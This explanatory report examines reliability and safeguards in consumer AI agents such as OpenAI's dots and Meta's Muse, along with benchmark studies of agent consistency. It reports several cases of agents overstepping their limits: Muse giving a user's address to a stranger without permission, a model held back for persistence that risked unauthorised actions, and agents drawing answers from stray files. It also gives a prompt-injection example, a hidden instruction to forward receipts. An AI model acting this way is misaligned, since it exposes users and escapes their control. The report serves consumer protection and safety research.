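# Reliability and user safety in multi-agent AI services for the general public

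## What multi-agent services are and what their users need

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. If a user asks about a cheaper internet contract, a chatbot answers with text, whereas an agent can look up the prices, fill in the new supplier's form and write to the old supplier. Large companies now offer agents to ordinary people. An agent can also pass work to other agents, or deal with agents that belong to shops, banks and strangers.

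Every agent runs a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, then repeats, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes. The loop lets an agent try another route when one fails. It also means that the person who set the goal doesn't choose most of the steps and may never see them.

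### A family trip booked by several agents

Suppose a parent asks an AI service to plan a week in Lisbon for four people during the school holidays, for no more than $4,000. One agent could do the whole job, but in a multi-agent system two or more agents share the work and use one another's outputs. One searches for flights, another compares hotels, and a third checks the baggage and passport rules. An agent called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to the others and assembles the result. The parent sees a chat window and, some minutes later, an itinerary with a price.

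Suppose the flight leaves on 3 April and lands on the 4th, but the flight agent passes on only the first date. The hotel agent books from the 3rd, so the family pays for a night they don't use, and the hotel may treat them as a no-show and release the room. The hotel agent acted correctly on the date it received, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong. More generally, Reid and colleagues write that failures "do not decompose across individual agents". They also note that the agents in a system may all be copies of one design, each with its own task and information, which will matter when one agent has to check another.

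### Three arrangements

Which company supplies the agents (the provider) makes a great difference to the user. In the simplest arrangement, one provider runs all the agents behind a single chat window. It can record every message between them, stop them all at once and repair the one that dropped the date.

In a second arrangement, the user's agent deals with a business's agent. For example, the parent's agent asks the hotel's agent for a family room and a late check-in. The two companies involved keep separate records and have different interests. Meta plans to use this arrangement for Muse, its personal agent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents securely interact with those of businesses. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief,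 expects the market to move away from agents that click through websites as a person would, but she expects uneven adoption among businesses wary of giving up their customer relationships. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that Amazon has already blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly.

The last kind is the open network, where agents with many owners meet and nobody is in charge. When the parent's agent asks other agents about holiday flats, those that reply may belong to landlords, resellers or fraudsters.

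These arrangements correspond roughly to three tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish by how much common governance the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs all the agents. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept an agreed set of rules, and each gives up some control. In "open environments", no central authority exists. At each successive tier, any one company has less control over the measures that protect people. The tiers fit consumer services only loosely. A user's agent on a shop's website may operate without any agreed rules, as Amazon's block on Muse suggests. The Australian study also assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so it does not directly analyse dealings between two private people's agents.

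Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents by design. The main exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts worker agents in parallel. Elsewhere, one agent usually handed the task and its full background to the next, and only one was active at a time. Consumers' own agents had also begun to use customer services that companies had built for people. The interactions between agents that matter most to the public are therefore partly in use and partly still planned, and there is less evidence about them than about single agents.

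### How many people use them

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and described it in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as "a secure, private personal AI agent". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October. Osmonbekov reports that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200.

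Weekly user counts are better than setup counts for estimating how many people could come to harm in a given week. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, using internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

OpenAI already has a much larger user base. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Most of these people use it as a chatbot. OpenAI announced its newer product, agents called dots, on 29 September in *Introducing dots*, which describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud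 computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, TechSpot reports. Dots first came only with more expensive plans, but on 2 December OpenAI added them to the $20-a-month Plus plan, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Since dots come with paid plans, the number of paying subscribers is only an upper limit on how many people now use them.

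These services offer to do ordinary jobs. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Requiring approval is one of several safeguards in the product. Even this small errand takes several steps: finding the receipt, matching the model, reading the policy, checking the deadline, and filling in the form.

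### Why a capable agent can still be unreliable

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is what an agent can do under given conditions, from reliability, which is whether it succeeds consistently when a task is repeated. They argue that reliability matters most in many settings, and they list ways in which language models fall short of it: inventing answers, losing track of long tasks, reacting to small changes in wording and misstating how confident they are. Two parents who ask for the same trip in slightly different words may therefore get different results. A demonstration in which an agent books a holiday perfectly shows that it is capable of the task, but is weak evidence that the next thousand bookings will go well.

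Researchers at Princeton have measured reliability separately from capability, but simple arithmetic is enough to show why long tasks are hard. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a task needs *n* steps, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61%. For a fifty-step task to succeed 99 times in 100, the agent could make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

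The usual remedy is a checker, often a second agent that inspects each step before it takes effect. If the checker catches and corrects four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and a task of fifty steps now succeeds about 90% of the time. This large gain from an imperfect checker is one of the better reasons to use several agents.

The gain depends on errors being independent, including from one step to the next. If an agent handles direct flights perfectly but repeatedly goes wrong on overnight ones, its errors spoil fewer trips overall than independent errors would at the same average rate, but they spoil nearly all the trips of people who fly overnight. The average error rate is therefore of little use to those travellers.

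Dependence between the worker and the checker is more damaging. A checker that is a copy of the worker is likely to misread a timetable in the same way. Suppose half of the worker's errors come from a blind spot that both agents share. The checker catches none of those and four in five of the rest, so it now stops only 40% of all errors. That leaves a 0.6% error rate per step, and all fifty steps succeed 74% of the time.

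| Steps in the task | No checker | Checker with independent errors | Checker that shares half the blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 55% |

Agents are likely to share blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents run from one specification, one flaw can repeat identically across all of them, a problem that a workforce of people who think separately does not have. A checker can also fail because the information it is given is wrong. In the Lisbon case, the hotel dates match the itinerary because both come from the same wrong entry, so a checker that only compares the two will find no error. To catch the mistake, it would have to check the airline's own page.

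A real service may do better than *p*ⁿ, because an agent that observes the outcome of its actions can notice a failed step and try again. But a retry helps only while the mistake can still be corrected. If the agent notices a wrong date after paying for a non-refundable room, the money is still lost.

### How far to rely on an agent

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability for a given task. Over-reliance means accepting results that should be checked, as when the parent approves the itinerary without opening it. Under-reliance means redoing work the agent has done properly, such as spending two hours repeating its search, or never giving it a job it does well. By the arithmetic above, a user who is right to trust an agent with a ten-step errand can be over-relying on it if they trust it equally with a fifty-step one.

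Users learn little about an agent's reliability from their own experience with it. If an agent succeeds on 90% of short errands, more than a third of users who give it ten will see no failures, yet they will have learned almost nothing about how it handles longer jobs. Users have even less to go on when agents settle matters among themselves, because a polished itinerary looks the same whether or not the work behind it was careful.

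People also need more than accuracy to trust an agent. *Consumer Trust, Real-World Impact, Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes a meeting of nearly 40 founders of agent companies. A recurring theme was that trustworthiness also depends on clear expectations, feedback and systems of recourse. When asked whom agents were loyal to, the founders gave answers ranging from the developers to "whoever holds the purse strings". Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while basic use stays free for consumers. An agent could steer the parent towards a hotel that pays such a fee and still count as a success in the chained-steps calculation, because it carried out every step correctly.

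### Three meanings of responsibility

When the family finds its room gone, "who is responsible?" could mean who caused the error, who had a duty to prevent it, or who must pay for it. The flight agent caused the error by dropping the arrival date. The duty to prevent it may have belonged to the provider, who could have tested for overnight flights, or to the parent, if the terms of service told users to read the itinerary before approving it. The cardholder the hotel charged bears the loss unless a contract or law requires someone else to cover it, or someone does so out of goodwill.

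An agent can only be the answer to the first of these. It has no money, and Reid and colleagues point out that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to it. They want an identifiable party to be accountable for every agent. Inside a company, a risk department can name that party before anyone switches the agent on. Consumers approve their own use, whether or not they have considered the risk.

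The cause of a failure gets harder to find as the number of agents grows. Reid and colleagues write that finding it is a matter of record keeping when there is a single agent. When there are several, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and some failures have no single faulty step. A card company can still refund a customer without learning which agent went wrong, and one speaker at the meeting that Consumer Reports attended expected a new kind of insurance for agents, modeled on the guarantees that PayPal and credit cards offer.

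### Four questions for any service

A person deciding whether to give an errand to a multi-agent service first needs to know how reliably it completes tasks of that kind and length over many repetitions.

How reliable a service needs to be also depends on how far its failures can be undone. Some actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can fully undo their effects. TechSpot reports that Muse told someone on Facebook Marketplace where its user lived and invited them over without the user's permission. Meta can change the software, but that person has already learned the address. An error rate that is low enough for restaurant bookings may be far too high for sharing a user's address.

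Users also need to know whom to complain to when something goes wrong, what that party had promised to do, and whether it will bear the loss. With a single provider, it is at least obvious where to complain, but once a hotel's agent and a payment company are involved, each party can blame the others.

The last question is what the user can see, including what the agent shows before it acts, what record it leaves, and whether that record covers the exchanges between agents or only their result. In the Lisbon case, the parent could have caught the mistake in a few seconds from a line reading "departs 3 April, lands 4 April, hotel from 3 April", but not from one reading "trip booked".

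## OpenAI's dots: the safeguards in a consumer product

OpenAI's dots are agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user, then learns how that person likes to work. At launch, dots ran on the GPT-6 Astra model, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

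OpenAI started with its more expensive plans because dots need a lot of computing power and because Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected a limited release to help the company and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The wider release on 2 December also included users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approval had taken longer.

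Bonifacic (2026) reported at launch, in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, that one person would soon be able to run several dots, although members of some workplace plans can still create only one personal dot each. A parent might have one dot look after household bills while another organises a school fair. Each dot has its own computer, so the two would keep their files apart, but they could still share mistakes. The consumer security site Xcelcor reports in *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) that a dot and ChatGPT share memories. If both dots draw on the same memory, an out-of-date address in it will mislead both of them, so their agreement will not show that the address is correct. A person with a single dot also enters a multi-agent system whenever that dot deals with a shop's agent.

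### A refund request from start to finish

OpenAI's example of a television that drops in price by $300 is a good test of the safeguards. Suppose the user bought the television three weeks ago, and the shop refunds the difference if its own price drops within 30 days of purchase. The user also has a receipt in their inbox for a similar model, bought for a relative in the summer. If the dot uses the wrong receipt for the claim, the shop will refuse it, and the deadline for the right claim may pass before anyone notices.

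The user first decides which accounts the dot can reach. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* lists Google Drive and email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, and notes that a dot can use only what its user connects. A dot without access to someone's health records can't pass them to a shop. But this errand needs the inbox, which holds both receipts, so the permission doesn't prevent a mix-up. The user can disconnect the inbox later, which ends the dot's access but doesn't recall anything the dot has already sent.

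The dot finds the price cut without being asked. TechSpot reports that OpenAI restricts this unsolicited research to read-only tools, so at this stage a dot can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. The worst immediate result is a bad suggestion, but the mistake can carry over into the next stage. If the dot has matched the discount to the relative's television by mistake, a user who replies "go ahead" starts the wrong claim.

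Once the user agrees, the dot opens the shop's website in its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls this "a protected workspace for each dot". If the dot downloads a harmful file while looking for the price-match policy, the file lands on the dot's computer instead of the user's laptop. Users can weaken this protection by also giving the dot access to their laptop. The workspace also can't contain the effects of what the dot sends out of it. The user can throw away a bad draft of the claim, but once the dot submits the form, the shop has it.

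The shop will probably require a login. Since December, a dot has been able to use one saved in ChatGPT's password manager, in 1Password or on the user's phone, if the user approves. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves the login's use, and the AI model never receives the password. A fraudulent page therefore can't trick the model into revealing it, and a user who reads the address has a chance to spot an imitation of the shop's site. A password pasted into the chat has no such protection. Xcelcor points out that the user approves the login once, not at every visit. The dot stays signed in until the session expires, so it could return to the shop a week later on a different errand. Clearing the site's cookies signs the dot out but doesn't undo anything it did while signed in.

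Users can also give a dot standing instructions, which OpenAI calls Custom Rules and presents as a way to set preferences. A user might rule out store credit, or tell the dot never to discuss anything but the refund. These rules prevent errors that the provider couldn't have recognised as errors, since many people would be happy with store credit. They help much less with problems the user didn't foresee. Few people would think to write a rule about similar televisions, for example, and a rule added after the mistake may help with later refunds but can't correct the current one.

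OpenAI also describes "a separate check before dots act". This resembles the second agent that inspects a first agent's steps, and its value likewise depends on what information it has and how independent it is. A check that compares the proposed action with the user's request should stop a dot that is about to return the television instead of claiming the difference. It could also help against prompt injection, in which an agent follows text planted in a page, message or file as if it came from its user. For example, a page about price matching might contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's receipts to an outside address. The check could block this action because the user's request doesn't call for it.

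The wrong receipt is harder to catch, because the claim looks like the one the user asked for. The check would have to open the inbox and compare model numbers. If it reads only the dot's summary, it will miss the error. It also has to catch the error before the dot acts, because it can't reverse an action it has let through. OpenAI concedes that its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

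The check matters more when an agent is persistent. Less than a day before OpenAI announced dots, it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in testing. TechSpot reports that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful when a shop ignores a dot's first message, but it could also lead the dot to respond to a refusal by trying something the user never agreed to.

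Then the dot asks for approval, as in OpenAI's example. Users can also approve emails before they go out, and they must approve every purchase, including those made through the payment feature ChatGPT Wallet. They have to take over to change a password or transfer money. Approval lets users stop any error that they can see in the request. They may recognise the relative's television if the screen shows the model number and the date of purchase, but not if it shows only "Send price-match request for your TV?" People also often approve requests without reading them. A user who approves the wrong claim can write to the shop and withdraw it, but can't take back private details in the message.

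Afterwards, the user can check the Activity view, which lists what the dot is doing and has done. Selecting a task shows each step, and Ortiz notes that users can stop or redirect work in progress. Xcelcor suggests looking once a week. Here the user has nine days left to claim, so a weekly check would reveal the mistake with at least two days to spare. If the deadline had been two weeks, it would already have passed. The view covers the dot's side of the exchange, so if the shop's own agent misread a correct claim, the explanation is probably in the shop's records.

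Xcelcor reports that users also can't view, delete or directly edit the individual memories that shape the dot's behaviour. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't delete what the dot already has. If the dot has stored the relative's television as the user's own, the user may see the bad claim but be unable to find the false memory behind it.

### From watching to approving

OpenAI required closer supervision of an earlier agent, whose user had to watch while it handled certain critical tasks (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025).

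| Action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | User takes over the browser and logs in | User approves a saved login or types it into a form |
| Sending an email | User must actively supervise | User can approve the email before it goes |
| Buying something | Agent asks for permission | User approves every purchase |
| Transferring money from a bank | Agent refuses | User takes over and makes the transfer |
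| Starting work | User gives a task or schedules a repeat | Dot also does its own research, with read-only tools |

The changes were gradual. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe another agent product, ChatGPT Work. Its users could already sign in with a password manager and then step away while the agent kept working.

The move towards approvals is easy to understand, because constant supervision would defeat the purpose of an agent that works around the clock. But a user who is asked only to approve the finished refund claim may not be able to tell that the dot opened the wrong receipt, a mistake they could have seen by watching it work.

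### Muse on the same points

Meta described Muse at launch as "secure" and "private", which is too general to compare with OpenAI's safeguards one by one. The documented incidents are more informative, though more about what went wrong than about how Meta designed the product.

Muse's disclosure of its user's home address on Facebook Marketplace is the most relevant incident. Stricter account permissions might not have helped, because an agent arranging the sale of a sofa may well need the seller's address. An approval screen showing the full message would have let the user stop it. A rule against sharing the address would also have helped, if the user had set one and the agent had followed it. TechSpot's account doesn't establish whether Muse lacked an approval step, the user had turned it off, or the agent ignored it. The incident is therefore good evidence that Muse's protections were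 inadequate for that task, but poor evidence that OpenAI's are better. TechSpot's account appeared the day after dots launched, when there had been little time for similar incidents to come to light.

Meta ran an internal experiment in which human contractors handled calls for Muse, and ended it after employees raised privacy concerns. One contractor made a racist remark during a call. Sandboxed computers and pre-action checks are designed to guard against software mistakes, and they offer little protection when the user doesn't know that a person is handling the call.

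The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has treated the two products almost identically. According to KBY Technologies, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme in November, and OpenAI agreed to one in December. KBY stresses that the ICO hasn't declared dots compliant. Shops may also treat the products alike. Amazon has blocked Muse and is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google, so a dot may be unable to pursue a refund there, however good its safeguards are.

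### What reviewers have found

Ortiz, a reporter who had been among the biggest sceptics of proactive agents, clicked on the dots tab and set one up almost immediately. Without further instructions, the dot began sending observations that Ortiz found amazing. This favourable review mainly concerns the quality of the dot's suggestions and gives little evidence about how often a dot makes mistakes when it acts. OpenAI describes an early tester whose dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after approval. That example does involve an action, but the company chose it.

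The easy setup that Ortiz praises has a drawback, because a person who starts using a dot with one click has probably not written any Custom Rules or looked through the permissions. In an article with the one-line description "Sure, seems safe," Bonifacic was less enthusiastic about the prospect of several dots per person.

### Whose job is it to prevent mistakes?

Other publications responded to the December release with instructions for users. Xcelcor listed four settings to check before letting a dot sign in, KBY Technologies recommended six steps, and Tom's Guide published *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*. The advice is sensible, but following it is a lot of safety work for customers who are paying to have work done for them.

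The main objection to relying on warnings and user-set rules is that they move responsibility from the company to the customer. OpenAI can learn how dots fail across a huge number of errands, while each customer sees only a few. Yet the customer has to guess in advance which rule will matter. After a failure, the company can also easily reply that the user ignored a warning, left a setting unchanged or approved the action. OpenAI was fairly explicit about this in the 2025 launch post, where it told users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent, and to disable connections they didn't need.

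The best reply is that people want to delegate different things. Amanda Caswell, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, is comfortable letting AI look for a better internet deal but considers signing up with a new provider a very different matter. Someone who hates paperwork may want the agent to do both. Forcing everyone to accept the stricter arrangement would make an AI provider's product less useful to many people, and the provider can't know each person's preferences unless they state them.

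It's a good reply for preferences, but it doesn't cover defects. People disagree about store credit, but nobody wants an agent to use the wrong receipt or obey hidden text on a web page. Protection against those errors should work for a customer who has never opened the settings menu. Some of OpenAI's safeguards meet that standard, including the read-only limit on background research and the requirement that users change their own passwords. The setting for website access is harder to defend. A user can choose "Always ask", which makes the dot ask permission before opening each new site, but OpenAI also offers "Always allow", which it says "is not recommended". A customer who picks the second option wants fewer interruptions, but that doesn't mean they accept the consequences of a malicious page.

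### What the companies have not published

Users could make these choices more sensibly if they had figures. Xcelcor and KBY Technologies both reviewed OpenAI's descriptions of the controls, and neither reports an error rate for dots. The most useful figures would be how often a dot completes a refund claim correctly, how many harmful actions the separate check misses, and how often planted instructions succeed. OpenAI admits that its defences don't eliminate prompt injection, but that could mean one attack in ten succeeds or one in a million, and the risk of giving a dot access to an inbox depends heavily on which.

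Xcelcor found that OpenAI hasn't published a list of the websites where dots can sign in. The television's owner may therefore not learn whether the shop is supported until the dot tries to sign in. It is also unclear what the British monitoring schemes will reveal. KBY Technologies found no start date, reporting schedule or definition of a problem in the ICO's statements on either dots or Muse. Neither OpenAI nor the ICO has said whether the public will see any of the reports.

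In the meantime, Xcelcor advises people to start with a site where a mistake would do little harm and to wait before using a dot with their bank. The price-match claim is a reasonable first task because, if the user checks what the dot is about to send, the worst outcome is probably a lost $300 refund.

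## The Princeton study of agent reliability

OpenAI and Meta haven't published error rates for their consumer agents, so the best evidence comes from outside researchers who run AI models through the same tasks repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these studies. The Princeton University group released a draft in February 2026, and the final version covers 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026.

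Most tests of agents report only accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. A user can't tell from that number whether an agent that did a job properly today will do it properly next week.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two agents that place weekly grocery orders are both 90% accurate. Agent A fails at random, one time in ten. Agent B always fails on the same tenth of orders, perhaps those with a substitution rule, and never on the rest. If a user repeats one order for five weeks, A has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting all five right. B has a 90% chance, because if it gets the order right the first week, it will get it right every week.

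Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* tries. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. To estimate either one, they run a task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and consider every possible group of *k* runs. The share of groups with no failures is pass^k, or C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83%, a pass@4 of 100%, and a pass^4 of 33%.

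For purchases, B's failures are much easier to limit. If every user keeps ordering, both agents average half a failure per user over the five weeks. But if B's users stop after their first failure, the average falls to a tenth. A's users can stop too, but they would be giving up on an agent that had a 90% chance of getting the next order right. The provider can also find the orders that B gets wrong and either fix or refuse them.

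This assumes that users notice the failure. B is also useless to someone who only places the kind of order it can't handle. A is better when a failure is obvious and harmless, such as when an agent can't load a timetable, because a second try raises A's success rate to 99% but doesn't change B's.

### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues examined how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means recognising when failure is likely, and safety, in the study's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. The study splits these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

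| Dimension | Measure | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one must edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
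| Consistency | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Technical faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Changed environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased requests ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
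| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of attempts that break no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of attempts that break a rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

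Outcome consistency distinguishes the two grocery agents. Over many runs, A would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and B would score 1. An agent that failed every order would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide catastrophic failures in an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

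### The two tests

The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The second, τ-bench (or TauBench), simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change or cancel bookings and issue refunds within the airline's policy. This agent works for the airline, so a consumer would deal with it as the other party in a transaction. Even if a user's own agent requested a refund correctly, the airline's agent could still issue the wrong amount.

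The researchers ran every task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed. They also had a model write five paraphrases of each request, and they injected faults such as failed logins and broken tools with a probability of 20%. In further runs, they changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules.

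### What the agents got right and wrong

The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the latest scores. Its newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability have brought small gains in reliability.

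Reliability improved less than task success, but the raw scores somewhat overstate the difference because reliability started much closer to its ceiling. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest-ranked one, the share of failed tasks fell from 83% to 25%, a factor of 3.3, while the distance from perfect reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4.

Three of the Princeton dashboard's detailed pages allow a closer comparison: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from early 2024, and GPT-5.2 is GPT-5.5's predecessor in the study.

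| Airline customer service | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Attempts with no broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

**Consistency.** These scores fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper's protocol. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. GPT-5.5 would then have succeeded in all three runs on about 70% of tasks. An agent with the same accuracy that failed at random would have done so on 50%. In this setting, GPT-5.5 behaves more like agent B than agent A. It is less consistent on open-ended work, with an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA against 0.84 on the airline tasks, according to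 Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Across the models, agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

**Robustness.** Most agents handled technical faults well but had more trouble with reworded requests. On the dashboard's averages, the agents lost between 4% and 24% of their normal accuracy when given paraphrased requests. The study gives "end my plan" as an example of a paraphrase of "cancel my subscription".

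**Predictability.** Calibration has improved noticeably, so stated confidence is now closer to the true success rate on average. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, hasn't improved reliably. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models lists a discrimination score of 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the airline tasks, where guessing would score 0.50. A service that interrupted its user only when that model reported low confidence would miss a large share of the model's mistakes.

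The predictability score also favors accurate agents. If GPT-5.5 had reported 79.5% confidence on every airline task, without distinguishing those it would fail, its Brier score would have been 0.837, close to its actual score of 0.844. Part of the apparent gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy, even though the study was designed to separate the two.

**Safety.** The rules required the airline agents to make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify identity, and resist customers who tried to get round the policy. Newer models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in about one attempt in sixteen. Its safety score is higher than that rate suggests, at 0.96, because the formula multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity: 1 − (0.064 × 0.6).

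Wrong amounts are hard for consumers to notice. A traveller sees at once that an agent has cancelled the wrong flight, but a $140 refund that should have been $180 looks correct to anyone who hasn't read the fare rules.

### Easy questions, asked again

The Princeton tests don't include the models behind the newest consumer agents. A Google team tested 18 more recent models in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), though on single questions without tools. The team wrote questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept those that at least one model in a test panel got wrong. The final 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

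| Model | Right on one try | Right four times out of four | Right four times out of four on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

To pass the test in the last column, a model must give sixteen correct answers in a row, so small differences between models grow. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but more than 29 points behind when all sixteen answers must be right. GPT-6 Astra, the model in OpenAI's dots at launch, fails the sixteen-answer test on about one family in six.

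On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is close to agent B because its mistakes fall on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. If its errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would have produced sixteen correct answers in a row only 70% of the time.

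Those questions are hard to recognise in advance. In most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it had trouble with just one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. A user who has seen an agent read one seat map correctly therefore can't be sure it will read the next one correctly. Images are the main weakness. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

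Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly. They did best on the visual questions, where the models did worst. This is encouraging for the use of confirmations, because a person checking an agent's work makes different mistakes than the agent does, provided the confirmation request shows them the seat map itself.

### Objections

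The Princeton benchmarks are small. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, and the difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 comes from a single task. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and they acknowledge that another might give different results. The evidence supports the broad pattern across 15 models much better than the order of any two models ranked next to each other.

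The researchers also had to correct problems with grading. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but they dropped 24 that contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Predictability and safety scores then rose for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stray file or public websites, and blocked access to both. Four readers spotted a mistake in the original outcome-consistency formula, which gave zero to any task with mixed results. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. These corrections make the current figures more trustworthy than the draft's, although a language model, which can also make mistakes, still judges the safety violations.

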